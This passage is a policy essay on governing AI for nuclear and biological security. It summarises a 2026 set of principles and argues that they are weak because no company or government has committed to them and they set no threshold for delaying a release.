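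The organizers published seven principles in June (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026). *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* calls on developers to assess new capabilities before releasing a model, to consider whether these would make weapons easier to acquire, and to support stronger oversight as the risks grow. It also calls for safeguards against AI-assisted attacks on nuclear sites, and for protecting the AI that inspectors use so that nobody can learn from it how to evade them. Restrictions on dangerous capabilities, it adds, should come with efforts to reduce the reasons states want weapons.

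The argument for such a forum is strong. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter observe that a company's decision to release a model can directly affect the risk from weapons of mass destruction. The company is usually the first to learn what its model can do, but it needs weapons experts to judge whether that is dangerous.

The principles are weak. Only the conference secretariat adopted them, so no company or government has promised to follow them. They also set no threshold at which a developer should delay a release. The biologists' agreement of 1975 was backed by public research money, but no public funder has similar power over the leading AI companies, which raise most of their money from investors and customers. Herzog and colleagues want a standing forum in which developers and outside experts decide together which capabilities need limits. Its usefulness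 will depend on whether companies share their test results with it before a release, and whether governments let experts with security clearances respond.
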